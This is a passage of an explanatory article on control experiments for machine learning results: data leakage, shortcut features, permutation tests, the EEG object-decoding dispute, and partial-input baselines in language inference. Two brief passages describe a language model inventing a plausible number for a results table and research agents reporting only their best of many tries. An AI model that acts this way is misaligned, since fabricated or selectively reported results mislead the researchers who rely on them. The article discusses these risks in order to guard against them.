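# Automated sanity checks and control experiments for machine learning results

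## Controls, baselines and the errors they are meant to catch

Most results in machine learning are scores. Researchers train a program on some examples, test it on others, and report how often it gets the answer right. Sanity checks and control experiments test whether that score means what the researchers think it means. A sanity check is a test that takes little effort and has a known right answer, which any sound procedure must pass. A control experiment, or control, is a run in which the experimenter removes or randomises the supposed cause of a result. If the claim is true, the result should disappear.

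Take an invented case. A team trains a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) to tell from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia. Half the scans in the collection show pneumonia, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier scores 92% on scans held back from training. The code ran to the end and the team copied the number correctly. The result could still be wrong in any of these ways:

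- Some patients had two scans, and one went into training while the other went into the test.
- Each hospital prints its own mark on its scans, and one hospital sees most of the pneumonia. The classifier learned the mark.
- The scoring script silently skips every scan on which the classifier gives no answer.
- The older method that the classifier beat scored 85%, but nobody had tuned it.
- A second training run, identical except for its random starting point, scores 88%.
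- The paper credits a new layer in the network, when the gain came from longer training.
- The team tried forty versions and reported the best.
- The figure of 92% stands in the draft but in no log. No run ever produced it.

Not one of these faults triggers an error message.

### The parts of an experiment

Researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the model to the training data, use the validation data to compare versions of the model or decide when to stop training, and should use the test data only for the final score. In practice, they don't always use these names consistently. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial for biomedical researchers, reserves the word "test" for data that play no part in development. By that definition, a "test" set that a team consults repeatedly during development is validation data.

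When data are scarce, researchers use cross-validation instead of a fixed split. They divide the data into, say, ten folds and train the model ten times, each time scoring it on the fold left out. What counts as one example depends on the claim being tested. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 stretches of brain recording from 30 people amount to 30 independent cases if the claim is that the model will work on a new person.

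The pipeline is everything between the raw data and the reported score: cleaning, feature selection (choosing which input variables the model sees), splitting, training, model choice and scoring. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the data. A baseline is a simpler or older method that a new method is compared with. The simplest baseline always gives the most common answer, and it would score 90% on a collection of scans if nine out of ten were healthy. An ablation removes or replaces one component of a system to see how the score changes.

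Controls are either negative or positive. A negative control removes the claimed cause, so the effect should disappear. A positive control deliberately introduces an effect or an error that the experiment or check should detect.

### Eight kinds of error

Leakage occurs when a model is trained or selected using information that would not be available in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort it into eight types. Four come from poor separation of training and test data: having no test set, preprocessing both sets together, selecting features using both sets, and leaving duplicates in the data. A fifth comes from using features that should not be available to the model. One study they cite predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. In the remaining three, the test set does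 not match the claim because it contains data from before the training period, other records of people in the training set, or an unrepresentative sample.

Leakage is common, and it can account for the results of a whole literature. Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected papers across 17 fields, which they regard as a lower bound. By May 2024, Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. In civil war prediction, every paper Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed that claimed complex models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, suffered from leakage. Once they corrected the errors, the advantage more or less disappeared.

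Shortcut features are a different problem, since the information really is in the input. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Their examples include image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and a real pneumonia classifier that had learned to identify hospitals, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed. An ordinary test set has the same layout as the training set, so it cannot show whether the network uses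 shape or position.

The border between leakage and shortcuts is blurry. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, count a pneumonia classifier's failure on images from another hospital as leakage. A workable rule is to call information leakage if it would be missing in real use, and a shortcut if it would be present but its link with the answer would break.

Code bugs can be harder to notice than people expect. The *common pitfalls* chapter of the manual for scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, demonstrates this with a program that rescales the training data but not the test data. The program runs without an error message and reports a mean squared error of 62.8, where the correct version gives 0.9. Researchers notice a bug like this in their own method because the result looks terrible, but they have much less reason to look for it in a rival method, where it makes their own result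 look much better by comparison.

More often, a baseline is weak because a team spends weeks tuning its new method and only an afternoon tuning the old one. The gap between the two scores then reflects the difference in tuning effort.

Sampling error is one reason noise can be mistaken for a gain. If the invented test set holds 200 independent scans, sampling error alone puts a 92% score between about 88% and 96%, without counting any variation from changing the seed. The error is much larger in small studies. Baygin and colleagues give a teaching example, with illustrative rather than measured figures, in which a team draws twenty random test sets of 18 patients from the same 120. Accuracy ranges from 77.8% to 94.4%, and the test set with the highest accuracy contains only one sick patient.

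A paper can report a correct score but credit the wrong component for it. Suppose a classifier reaches 92% because of its training schedule, but the paper credits a new layer. Other teams will then copy the layer when they should have copied the schedule.

Selective reporting can make noise look like a real result. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) calculate how often this happens in *Phantom Evidence*. Suppose an analysis of pure noise looks convincing one time in fifty. If a team tries twenty independent analyses and reports the best, the chance that it looks convincing is 1 − (1 − 1/50)^20, or about one in three. With roughly 35 analyses, the chance rises to about one in two.

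The last error is reporting a number that no run produced. A person can invent a figure, and a language model drafting a results table can fill an empty cell with something plausible. Retraining cannot show that a number was invented, because it may happen to be close to the true result. The evidence is in the paper's artifacts, meaning its code, logs, configuration files and raw outputs.

### The logic common to all controls

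Every control follows the same steps. Say what the score should be if the claimed cause is absent. Run that condition. Compare.

Another example in the scikit-learn manual generates 200 data points with 10,000 random features each, then assigns each point one of two labels at random. There is nothing to learn, so accuracy should be near 50%. The faulty version selects the 25 features that best match the labels across all the data before splitting the data into training and test sets, and its accuracy is 76%. With so many random features, some match the labels by chance, and selecting on all the data favors those that also match in the test set. The corrected version splits the data first and selects features using only the training set, and its accuracy is 50%.

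Scores from random guessing vary between runs. The library's default split leaves 50 items in the test set here, so guessing would score between about 36% and 64% in roughly 95 runs out of 100. A score of 76% is well outside that range. A score of 58% would have been inconclusive, and the run would have needed repeating with fresh random labels.

Why does this count as evidence about a real result? Kamitani and Shirakawa put it as a ratio. Write T for "the claim is true" and C for "the result looks convincing". The weight of a convincing result is then

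Pr(C | T) / Pr(C | not T),

the chance of such a result if the claim is true, divided by its chance if the claim is false. In a reasonably powerful experiment the top of the fraction is already close to 1, so nearly everything depends on the bottom, and the bottom is what a negative control measures. In their illustration, a criterion that true results meet 95% of the time and spurious ones 90% of the time has a ratio of about 1.06, which is next to worthless. A stricter criterion that true results meet 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time has a ratio of 90.

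They add that the control must run through the whole analysis, including data splits and the choice of what to report. This condition is easy to violate. In the scikit-learn example, someone could select the 25 features with the original labels, then shuffle the labels and retrain. The chosen features have no relation to the new labels, so accuracy drops to 50% and the control passes even though the leak remains. The labels have to be shuffled before the first step that uses them.

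### Planted effects and planted errors

A negative control that comes out clean has two possible explanations. Either there was nothing to find, or the experiment could not have found it. Laboratory scientists deal with this by running a positive control alongside. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, describe a screen for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective coating. Some wells receive no compound, and biofilm must grow there. Others receive an antibiotic that reliably stops all growth, and none must appear. If either set of wells misbehaves, the readings for the new compounds may be unreliable. (Hunter and colleagues prefer the terms "null" and "non-null", since a positive control can perfectly well have a negative effect.)

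One control in machine learning is to plant the right answer among a method's inputs. *Extension of Transformational Machine Learning* (2023) describes such a test for a method that makes predictions from the outputs of models trained on other datasets. The experimenter replaces one of those outputs with the output for the target dataset, and the method's performance should rise if the code is correct.

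Checks need testing, just as methods do. Suppose a team writes a script to find copies of training scans in the test set, and the script reports none. That is reassuring only if the script can find copies, so the team plants a hundred, some cropped and some slightly brighter, and runs it again. If it flags sixty, the real test set could still contain a fair number of undetected copies. If it flags none, the original report is no evidence that the test set is clean. The faulty scikit-learn script serves the same purpose for the random-label test, which detects the leak deliberately put into the script.

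### What a passed control rules out

A passed control rules out only the errors that would have changed its outcome. For example, shuffling the labels across all scans drops the pneumonia classifier's accuracy to 50%, as it should. But the shuffle breaks the label's link to the hospital mark as well as its link to the lungs, so a classifier that relies on hospital marks also passes. Retraining on scans with the lungs blacked out and the edges left intact would catch this error, because accuracy would stay well above 50%.

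The patients with two scans are a subtler case, because whether the control detects the error depends on how the team shuffles the labels. If the team shuffles scan by scan, a patient's two scans usually get unrelated labels, so recognising the patient doesn't help the model and the control passes. If the team shuffles patient by patient, the two scans still share a label, so recognising the patient does help and accuracy stays above chance.

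Controls that look for changes in the score will miss errors that barely affect it. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), a benchmark that introduces leaks on purpose, found that including test data when scaling variables or filling in missing values had near-zero effects. A leak with no effect on one dataset does no harm there, but its effect can be larger in another pipeline. Errors can also hide each other. *Negative controls*, a discussion of the method in epidemiology, warns that opposing biases may cancel and produce a clean-looking null result, and that a control can be triggered by a bias other than the one it was meant to detect. *Negative controls and how to use them*, another epidemiology guide, therefore recommends that researchers specify the source and expected direction of the bias beforehand.

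A failed control also needs interpretation. When accuracy stays high on shuffled labels, Baygin and colleagues advise checking the shuffling procedure as well as the pipeline. Sometimes no clean control exists. Kamitani and Shirakawa note that if the claimed phenomenon produces the surface features that make a result convincing, one cannot remove the phenomenon and keep the features. The best available substitute is agreement among several imperfect controls.

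### What makes a control automatable

A program can run a control unattended if the change to the pipeline is mechanical, someone knows in advance what result to expect, and there is enough compute available for the reruns.

Shuffling a column and moving a line of code from before the data split to after it are both mechanical steps. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study across 2,047 datasets, compares results with and without each leak, using the same dataset, model and folds so that the leak is the only difference. However, Kapoor and Narayanan say that deciding whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the field, and they offer no general procedure for it.

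The expected score is simplest to work out for random labels, where it equals the score from guessing on that mix of classes. If an ablation removes a component that matters, the score should drop, though nobody can say beforehand by how much. A program can still run the ablation and report the difference, but a person has to judge what it means.

The amount of computation a check needs depends on how many times the pipeline fits a model. Baygin and colleagues work through an exhaustive search over five settings with four values each, which makes 1,024 combinations, inside a cross-validation with ten outer and five inner folds. That takes 10 × (5 × 1,024 + 1) = 51,210 fits. Running the whole pipeline on a hundred shuffles of the labels would take over five million, which may be feasible for a linear classifier but is not for a large network. Trying 100 random combinations instead of all 1,024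 reduces a single run to 5,010 fits. Other safeguards add almost no computation. Keeping all of a patient's scans in the same fold generally leaves the number of fits unchanged, and checking a reported number against the logs requires no training.

Research agents make these controls more urgent. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, define these agents as systems driven by a language model that carry out at least one stage of research and choose their own next action within it. A finished paper used to imply that somebody had spent months with the data and might have noticed anything odd. An agent can produce a paper without anyone having looked at the data, and it can try forty versions overnight, so selective reporting takes almost no effort. Ding and colleagues warn that the claim in such a manuscript may rest on a weak baseline, a run that nobody can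 reproduce, or a result picked afterwards from many attempts. An agent that can edit and rerun a pipeline can also shuffle its labels, so controls take less effort too, but somebody, or the agent itself, still has to decide to run them.

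## Shuffled labels and the decoding of images from brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In 2017 Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell from EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at, and that it was right 82.9% of the time. Guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. Earlier work had distinguished at most 12 kinds, with about 29% accuracy. Several later papers used the same recordings, some to generate pictures of what people were seeing.

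Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, argue that the network had learned to recognise something other than the objects. Six people each looked at 2,000 photographs, 50 from each class, for half a second each. All 50 photographs of a class appeared one after another in a 25-second block, followed by ten seconds of blank screen. The team then divided the photographs into training, validation and test sets, so every test photograph came from a block that also supplied many training photographs.

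EEG signals drift as skin voltages and alertness slowly change, so two recordings made seconds apart resemble each other more than two made minutes apart. Because each person saw each class in a single block, a network could get the class right just by distinguishing one stretch of time from another.

### Separating the class from the block

Li and colleagues first ran the released code on the original data, and it scored 93.7%. They then gave the network a single millisecond of each recording, picked at random, instead of the usual 440, and it still scored 92.9%. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so one millisecond should carry very little of it.

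Next they recorded one person looking at the same 2,000 photographs twice, once in the original block order and once in random order. On the unfiltered block-order recordings, two of their five classifiers scored 100%. On the random-order recordings, all five scored between 0.7% and 2.7%, which is chance level.

That drop has two possible explanations, because random order breaks the link between drift and class but might also weaken the brain's response to each picture. So Li and colleagues took the random-order recordings and gave each block its own label, shared by all 50 unrelated photographs in it. Although the labels were unrelated to what the person saw, one classifier scored 100% on them, another scored 99.8%, and the kind of network used in 2017 scored 76.7%.

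Two further tests used the original recordings. Removing frequencies below 14 cycles per second cut the 2017 network's accuracy from about 93% to 32.4%. The 2017 paper had reported using such a filter, but the 2017 team told Li and colleagues by email that this was a misprint. Training on five people and testing on the sixth reduced accuracy to between 1.8% and 4.2%. This result is weaker evidence, because EEG differs so much from person to person that a classifier could fail on a new person even if it had learned real responses to pictures.

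The 2017 paper also claimed that a representation learned from EEG could help a computer classify images. Li and colleagues replaced the EEG-derived codes with a random list of numbers for each class, plus noise. A classifier using these random codes reached 95.9% accuracy on new photographs from 30 classes, compared with 94.9% for the image network's output. If random codes work as well as EEG-derived ones, the brain data are not improving the classification.

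### The original authors' answer

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, concede that the 2017 analysis used unfiltered data and that drift inflated the score, but deny that drift explains all of it. When they filtered the data to keep only activity between 55 and 95 cycles per second, the 2017 network scored 21.8% and a newer one 48.8%. They argue that slow drift is unlikely to contaminate a signal that fast.

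They also tested the networks on the ten seconds of blank screen between blocks. A network that recognised drift should assign a blank stretch to the class just before or just after it. Guessing would do this 5% of the time, and their four networks did it between 3.8% and 9.1% of the time. When they repeated the random-order experiment with meaningless block labels, accuracy was between 5.1% and 11.4%, where chance is 2.5%.

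Those figures are far below the ones in the published critique, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*. Li's group recorded six people for that paper, and their best network averaged 53.4% on block-order recordings and 53.3% on random-order recordings with block labels. Palazzo and colleagues blame the gap on the critics' sessions, which lasted over 23 minutes with no reported breaks, compared with about four minutes in 2017. They say recordings of bored viewers contain little response to the pictures and a lot of drift. They also object that the critics trained a separate classifier for each person instead of pooling the data.

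They are probably right that the amount of drift depends on the session, and the critique may overstate how much there was in the 2017 recordings. But 48.8% is not yet evidence of decoding, because the photographs were divided as in 2017, so training and test items still share blocks. A filter removes slow changes in voltage, but the strength of fast activity can also rise and fall over minutes, for example as a viewer tires or tenses a muscle. The blank-screen test cannot rule this out, since a network trained on recordings of people looking at pictures may do badly on a blank screen for other reasons.

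The result hardest to reconcile with the original claim comes from Palazzo and colleagues, whose four networks scored between 2.1% and 3.0% when the photographs were shown in random order and labelled correctly. They attribute this to the pictures following one another so quickly that the responses overlap. That may be so, but neither group decoded the class when it was not tied to recording time. Two designs would help to settle whether this is possible. One is random order with irregular gaps between pictures, which Palazzo and colleagues describe as the fair test. The other is several separate blocks per class, with whole blocks held back for testing. The 2017 recordings cannot be used for the second design, because each person saw each class in only one block.

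### The permutation test

Li and colleagues could make new recordings. Most researchers have to work with the data they already have, and for them the usual control is a permutation test:

1. Run the pipeline on the real labels and note the score.
2. Shuffle the labels. Each class keeps the same number of examples, but the labels no longer have any systematic link with the inputs.
3. Rerun the pipeline from the first step that uses labels, and note the new score.
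4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are m shuffled scores.
5. Count how many of them match or beat the real score. Call this number b.

The p-value is then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

*Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (Arias, Arratia and Duarte-López, 2017) uses this formula to test the null hypothesis that inputs and labels are independent. If that hypothesis is true, the real labelling is like one more shuffle, and its score is equally likely to land at any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. The 1s added in the formula count the real labelling among the possibilities. They also keep p above zero, because a finite number of shuffles could not justify a p of zero.

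*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) uses recordings from 36 people with Alzheimer's disease and 29 healthy controls. Zare fed the recordings through REVE, a large network already trained on other EEG data, and trained a small classifier, or probe, on REVE's output. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives 0.5.

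The probe's AUROC was 0.860 with the real diagnoses. Zare then shuffled the diagnoses among the participants 100 times, retraining the probe each time, and the average AUROC fell to 0.507. None of the shuffled scores reached 0.860, so b = 0 and p = 1/101, or 0.0099. This is the smallest p-value that 100 shuffles can produce, however strong the effect. A p-value below 0.001 would require at least 1,000 shuffles.

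In the same table, a probe on REVE's output for telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia scored 0.670. Nine of the 100 shuffles matched or beat that score, so p was 10/101, or 0.099. With another pretrained network, only one shuffle matched or beat the real score, so p was 2/101, or about 0.02. There are six such tests in all, and a common correction for multiple tests divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by their number, which gives 0.0083. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099, so no test can pass the corrected threshold. A study that plans to use this correction for six tests therefore needs a larger m.

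A single shuffle is a reasonable quick check on a large dataset but close to useless on a small one, where shuffled scores vary more. In the Alzheimer's test their standard deviation was 0.114, so one shuffle could easily have scored 0.62 by luck and looked like a leak. In a seizure-detection task, where Zare shuffled the labels of 9,712 four-second stretches within patients, the standard deviation was only 0.010.

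### What a small p-value leaves open

Rejecting independence means only that the score depends on the labels somehow, so the classifier may still be poor. Arias and colleagues ran more than 2,331 combinations of classifier and dataset. In 182 of them, the p-value was at most 0.045 but the F-score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was below 0.5.

A small p-value also does not show why the classifier works. Zare trained probes to tell which of two datasets a recording came from. Their AUROC was 1.000, and it fell to about 0.5 when the dataset labels were shuffled. The permutation test therefore confirmed that the networks' output identifies the dataset, but it could not show whether the probes relied on differences in equipment, hospital or patients. A diagnostic classifier that relied on such differences would also pass the test.

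A different shuffle tests a narrower null hypothesis, that the features are independent within each class. The experimenter keeps the labels fixed and shuffles each feature separately among the examples of the same class. This preserves each feature's relationship with the label but breaks the relationships between features within a class. Suppose that two features are each 0 or 1, in equal proportions, and that a patient is sick exactly when the two are equal. Neither feature predicts sickness alone, but a classifier that combines them scores 100%, which falls to 50% after this shuffle. If a complicated network scores the same before and after, it gains nothing from combining features, and a much simpler method might do as well.

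### Choosing among thousands of noise features

Permutation tests are most useful when someone has selected features on all the data before cross-validation. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), a paper on a software package for detecting leakage in biomedical studies, cites Ambroise and McLachlan's 2002 discussion of this error in gene-expression research.

Imagine 20 patients and 5,000 genes, each of which reads either "high" or "low". Every reading is a coin flip, so no gene has anything to do with the disease. The chance that a given gene matches the diagnosis in at least 18 of the 20 patients is

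(190 + 20 + 1) / 2^20 = 211 / 1,048,576,

or about one in 5,000. Among 5,000 genes there should be about one that does it. Say the best gene matches in exactly 18.

A team picks this gene using all 20 patients and then cross-validates, leaving out one patient at a time. In every fold, the data from the other 19 patients support the rule that "high" means sick, and the rule correctly classifies 18 of the 20 left-out patients. The reported accuracy is therefore 90%, although it would be 50% on new patients. If the team had chosen the gene again in each fold, using only the other 19 patients, cross-validation would also have given an accuracy near 50%.

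If the team shuffles the diagnoses and reruns everything, including the choice of gene, some other gene among the 5,000 candidates will match the new labels nearly as well. About 63 shuffles in 100 will reach 90% accuracy or more, so p is about 0.63, and nearly all of the shuffled scores will lie between 85% and 95%. The team should look at the range of shuffled scores as well as p, because if one gene really were linked to the disease, p could be small even though the reported accuracy was too high. Shuffled scores far above 50% would still reveal the leak.

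If the team shuffles the labels only after choosing the gene, the test misses the leak, as it would in the scikit-learn example. With 100 shuffles, p will most likely be 1/101.

The permutation test that takes the least compute goes wrong in the same way. It keeps the finished predictions and shuffles only the labels they are scored against, without retraining. In the gene example, the predictions match 18 of the real labels and typically about ten of the shuffled ones, so the leaky result passes. The test can show that predictions and labels agree more than expected by chance, but not whether the agreement comes from leakage. Here, the pipeline had already used the real labels to choose the gene. For some kinds of task, bioLeak can run audits that refit the models on permuted labels. With five folds and 100 shuffles, refitting takes 500 extra model fits, while the test on fixed predictions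 takes none.

### Where to shuffle

Shuffling also exposes the leak caused by oversampling before the split. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients are sick, and a team balances the classes by copying each sick patient's record until it appears four times, making 80 sick records. The team then divides all the records into five folds at random. More than 99% of the sick records in a test fold will have an identical copy in training. A classifier that gives each patient the label of the most similar training record will get almost all of these right, and about 76% of the healthy ones, for an average of about 88%, even if the labels are random. If the team shuffles the labels before copying, the score will stay near 88%, which reveals the error.

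Row-by-row shuffling does not detect copies already in the raw data, for the same reason it does not detect patients with two scans. Finding the copies requires a search for duplicates.

Shuffling the labels can expose a leak from a feature derived from the label, but only if the feature is recomputed from the shuffled labels. In an example by Korkmaz, 40 people have three measurements each, and a model tested on people it has not seen scores an AUROC of 0.54. Korkmaz then adds a column with the share of each person's measurements that are labeled "case", and the AUROC rises to 0.92 with the same folds. If the labels are shuffled before the code computes this column, each person's average still includes the label to be predicted. With evenly split random labels, the column alone then gives an AUROC of about 0.81, which exposes the leak. But if the column was already in the data file, shuffling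 breaks its link with the labels, and the test misses the leak.

Some leaks don't involve labels. In *PRAISE*, a workflow for scientists who don't program, Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues (2026) recommend checking whether normalisation or feature selection used the complete dataset before the split. Label shuffling exposes the leak from feature selection if the selection uses the labels, but it will generally miss the leak from normalisation, which works the same way whatever the labels are.

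### What to shuffle

The EEG error passes the ordinary permutation test with the lowest possible p-value, 1/(m + 1). Shuffling the 2,000 photograph labels one by one scatters every class across all the blocks, so drift no longer predicts the label and accuracy falls to about 2.5%.

The experimenter has to shuffle labels by group to detect a block effect. Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Scores*, propose this for biomedical studies that take thousands of images from a few dozen specimens, patients or animals. All images from one specimen share a label, and the experimenter shuffles the labels among specimens before retraining. If the classifier only recognises specimens, it does just as well with the shuffled labels, so the p-value is large.

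The drawback is that the smallest possible p now depends on the number of groups, however many images there are. With three resistant and three susceptible bacterial samples, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two names throughout doesn't change the score, so the real arrangement always ties with its swapped version, and p can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10. (The real arrangement is already among the 20, so the formula doesn't need 1 added to the numerator and denominator.) Even a hundred thousand images from these six samples couldn't bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05. With four samples of each kind, there are 70 arrangements, and the minimum is about 0.03.

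The group-wise test cannot give a significant result for a single viewer in the 2017 experiment. There were 40 blocks, one for each of the 40 classes, so shuffling the block labels only renames the classes. Every shuffle gives the same score, apart from the randomness of training, and p is close to 1. This result is correct because one person's recordings contain no information that could separate the object from the time at which it appeared, and separating them required showing the photographs in a different order.

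### Shuffled test labels and the best checkpoint

Permuted labels can also help measure how much selection raised a score. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, audited detectors of unusual graphs, such as molecules with an odd structure. These detectors train only on normal graphs. But the code of UB-GOLD, a benchmark for them, saves the model at many points in training and reports whichever saved version, or checkpoint, scores best on the test labels. Eight of 14 other code bases also used test labels to choose checkpoints or settings. Across nine datasets, UB-GOLD's rule raised the average AUROC of 12 detectors by 5.12 points out of 100 compared with taking the last checkpoint (95% confidence interval 3.97 to 6.24).

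Part of that gain could be luck, and Lu and Yan permuted the test labels as one check on this. With permuted labels, every checkpoint has an expected AUROC of exactly 50 points, so any excess in the best one's score comes from selecting the highest. With 50 normal and 50 unusual graphs, for example, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is about 5.8 points, and the best of ten independent checkpoints would average about 59. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the true excess should be smaller. The detectors never train on these labels, which are first used to choose the checkpoint. The check can therefore start at that step and needs no retraining if the checkpoints' outputs have been saved.

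In a separate test, Lu and Yan estimated how much of the gain over the last checkpoint was due to luck. They chose the checkpoint on one half of the labelled test graphs and scored it on the other half, and about half of the gain disappeared. The remaining gain suggests that labels do help to find a better checkpoint, but a detector meant to work without labelled anomalies would not have those labels.

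### Errors caught, errors missed and cost

| Error | Shuffling rows before the whole pipeline | Shuffling whole groups before the whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Feature selection on all the data, using labels | Caught | Caught |
| Oversampling before the split | Caught | Caught |
| Duplicates in the raw data | Missed | Caught if the copies share a group |
| Ready-made column derived from the label | Missed | Usually missed |
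| Time blocks, batches or repeated patients split between training and test | Missed | Caught if each class has several groups |
| Normalisation on all the data | Usually missed | Usually missed |

A permutation test with m shuffles requires m extra runs of the pipeline. Nineteen are enough to reach p = 0.05, which with five-fold cross-validation means 95 model fits, or more if the pipeline also tunes settings. This takes little computation when only the last stage needs retraining. Zare ran the whole study on a laptop because the large networks stayed fixed and only the probes needed retraining. Most teams can't train a large network from scratch a hundred times, so they may have to settle for one or two shuffles. The control that decided the EEG case didn't need much computation, but it required a new recording session of about 23 minutes.

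## Scrambled and partial inputs in tests of language inference

Shuffling the labels tests whether a score depends on them. Researchers can also keep the labels and remove part of the input. If a model still gets the answers right, the benchmark doesn't require the missing part. Much of the evidence on this control comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

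Each item has a premise and a hypothesis. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so it is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so it is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. The example comes from the instructions for SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 such pairs. Paid workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

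### Answering without the premise

Nobody can say whether a hypothesis follows from a premise they haven't seen, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always gives the most common label, which scores 34.3% on SNLI. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier using only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypothesis, and it scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied sources, it scored 53.9%, against 35.4% for the most common label.

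Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same control on ten datasets, using a neural network that was given only the hypothesis. The network scored 69.0% on SNLI, and on six datasets it did better than always guessing the most common label. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which was also given the premise, scored 80.6%.

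Both groups traced the scores to the way people write hypotheses to order. An easy way to contradict a caption is to deny that anyone is there or to put everyone to sleep. Poliak and colleagues scored each word w by how often it occurs with each label l:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w).

In one count, all 52 uses of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping". Gururangan and colleagues found that "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment, because workers replaced a specific word with a general one. "Tall" and "because" are associated with neutral hypotheses, since they add details that the caption neither confirms nor rules out. "Cat" is associated with contradiction, probably because many of the photos show dogs. Length is also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral.

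Some of these cues are more objectionable than others. In one of Poliak and colleagues' datasets, false hypotheses were often ungrammatical, which has nothing to do with inference. In another, their classifier correctly accepted that some experts were sentient and rejected the same statement about a campaign. That distinction depends on knowledge about the world, which a good system should have. The control shows that the classifier could answer correctly without the premise, but someone has to read the items to find out why.

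Hypotheses written by a language model also contain cues to the label. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), two classifiers trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 82% and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, without being given the premises.

A hypothesis-only score also depends on the classifier. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) reports that T5-XXL, a much larger network, scored 64.2% on MultiNLI from hypotheses alone, about ten points more than the simple word-based classifier. The score is therefore a lower bound on how much information about the labels the hypotheses contain.

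### Whether ordinary models take the shortcut

Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three ordinary models, trained on both sentences, scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But a model that used these cues exactly as their classifier did would score zero on the hard items, so the ordinary model must also have been doing something else.

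Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether models trained on both sentences ignore the premise. They took items that a hypothesis-only model got right and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored premises would have kept its old answer. The models trained on both sentences generally used the new premise, even where the hypothesis alone strongly suggested a different label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and found that some models rely on the partial input, depending on the task and the data.

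### When a partial-input baseline fails

A low hypothesis-only score is weaker evidence than it looks. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by planting a cue that no partial-input baseline can find. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F):

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
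|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every code word appears equally often with every label, so neither code word alone predicts the label. A model that sees both can score 100% without understanding any of the sentences.

Real data contain weaker versions of the same thing. Using BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, Feng and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy on SNLI from hypotheses alone. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, so with one extra word the model solved 15% of the items that had been "hard". One such item pairs the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" with the noun "camera". In the training captions, children near a camera tend to be smiling, so the model predicts "contradiction".

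This matters when designers use partial-input baselines to filter a benchmark. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice test whose designers chose wrong answers that fooled a set of partial-input classifiers. BERT, which read the full input, still solved it easily.

### Shuffling words at three stages

Shuffling the words of a sentence is a finer intervention than removing the sentence, because it keeps all the words and destroys only their order, which carries much of the grammar in English. The effect depends heavily on when the experimenter shuffles them. Models like BERT first learn from a large body of text by guessing hidden words (pretraining), then learn a particular task from labelled examples (fine-tuning), and are then tested.

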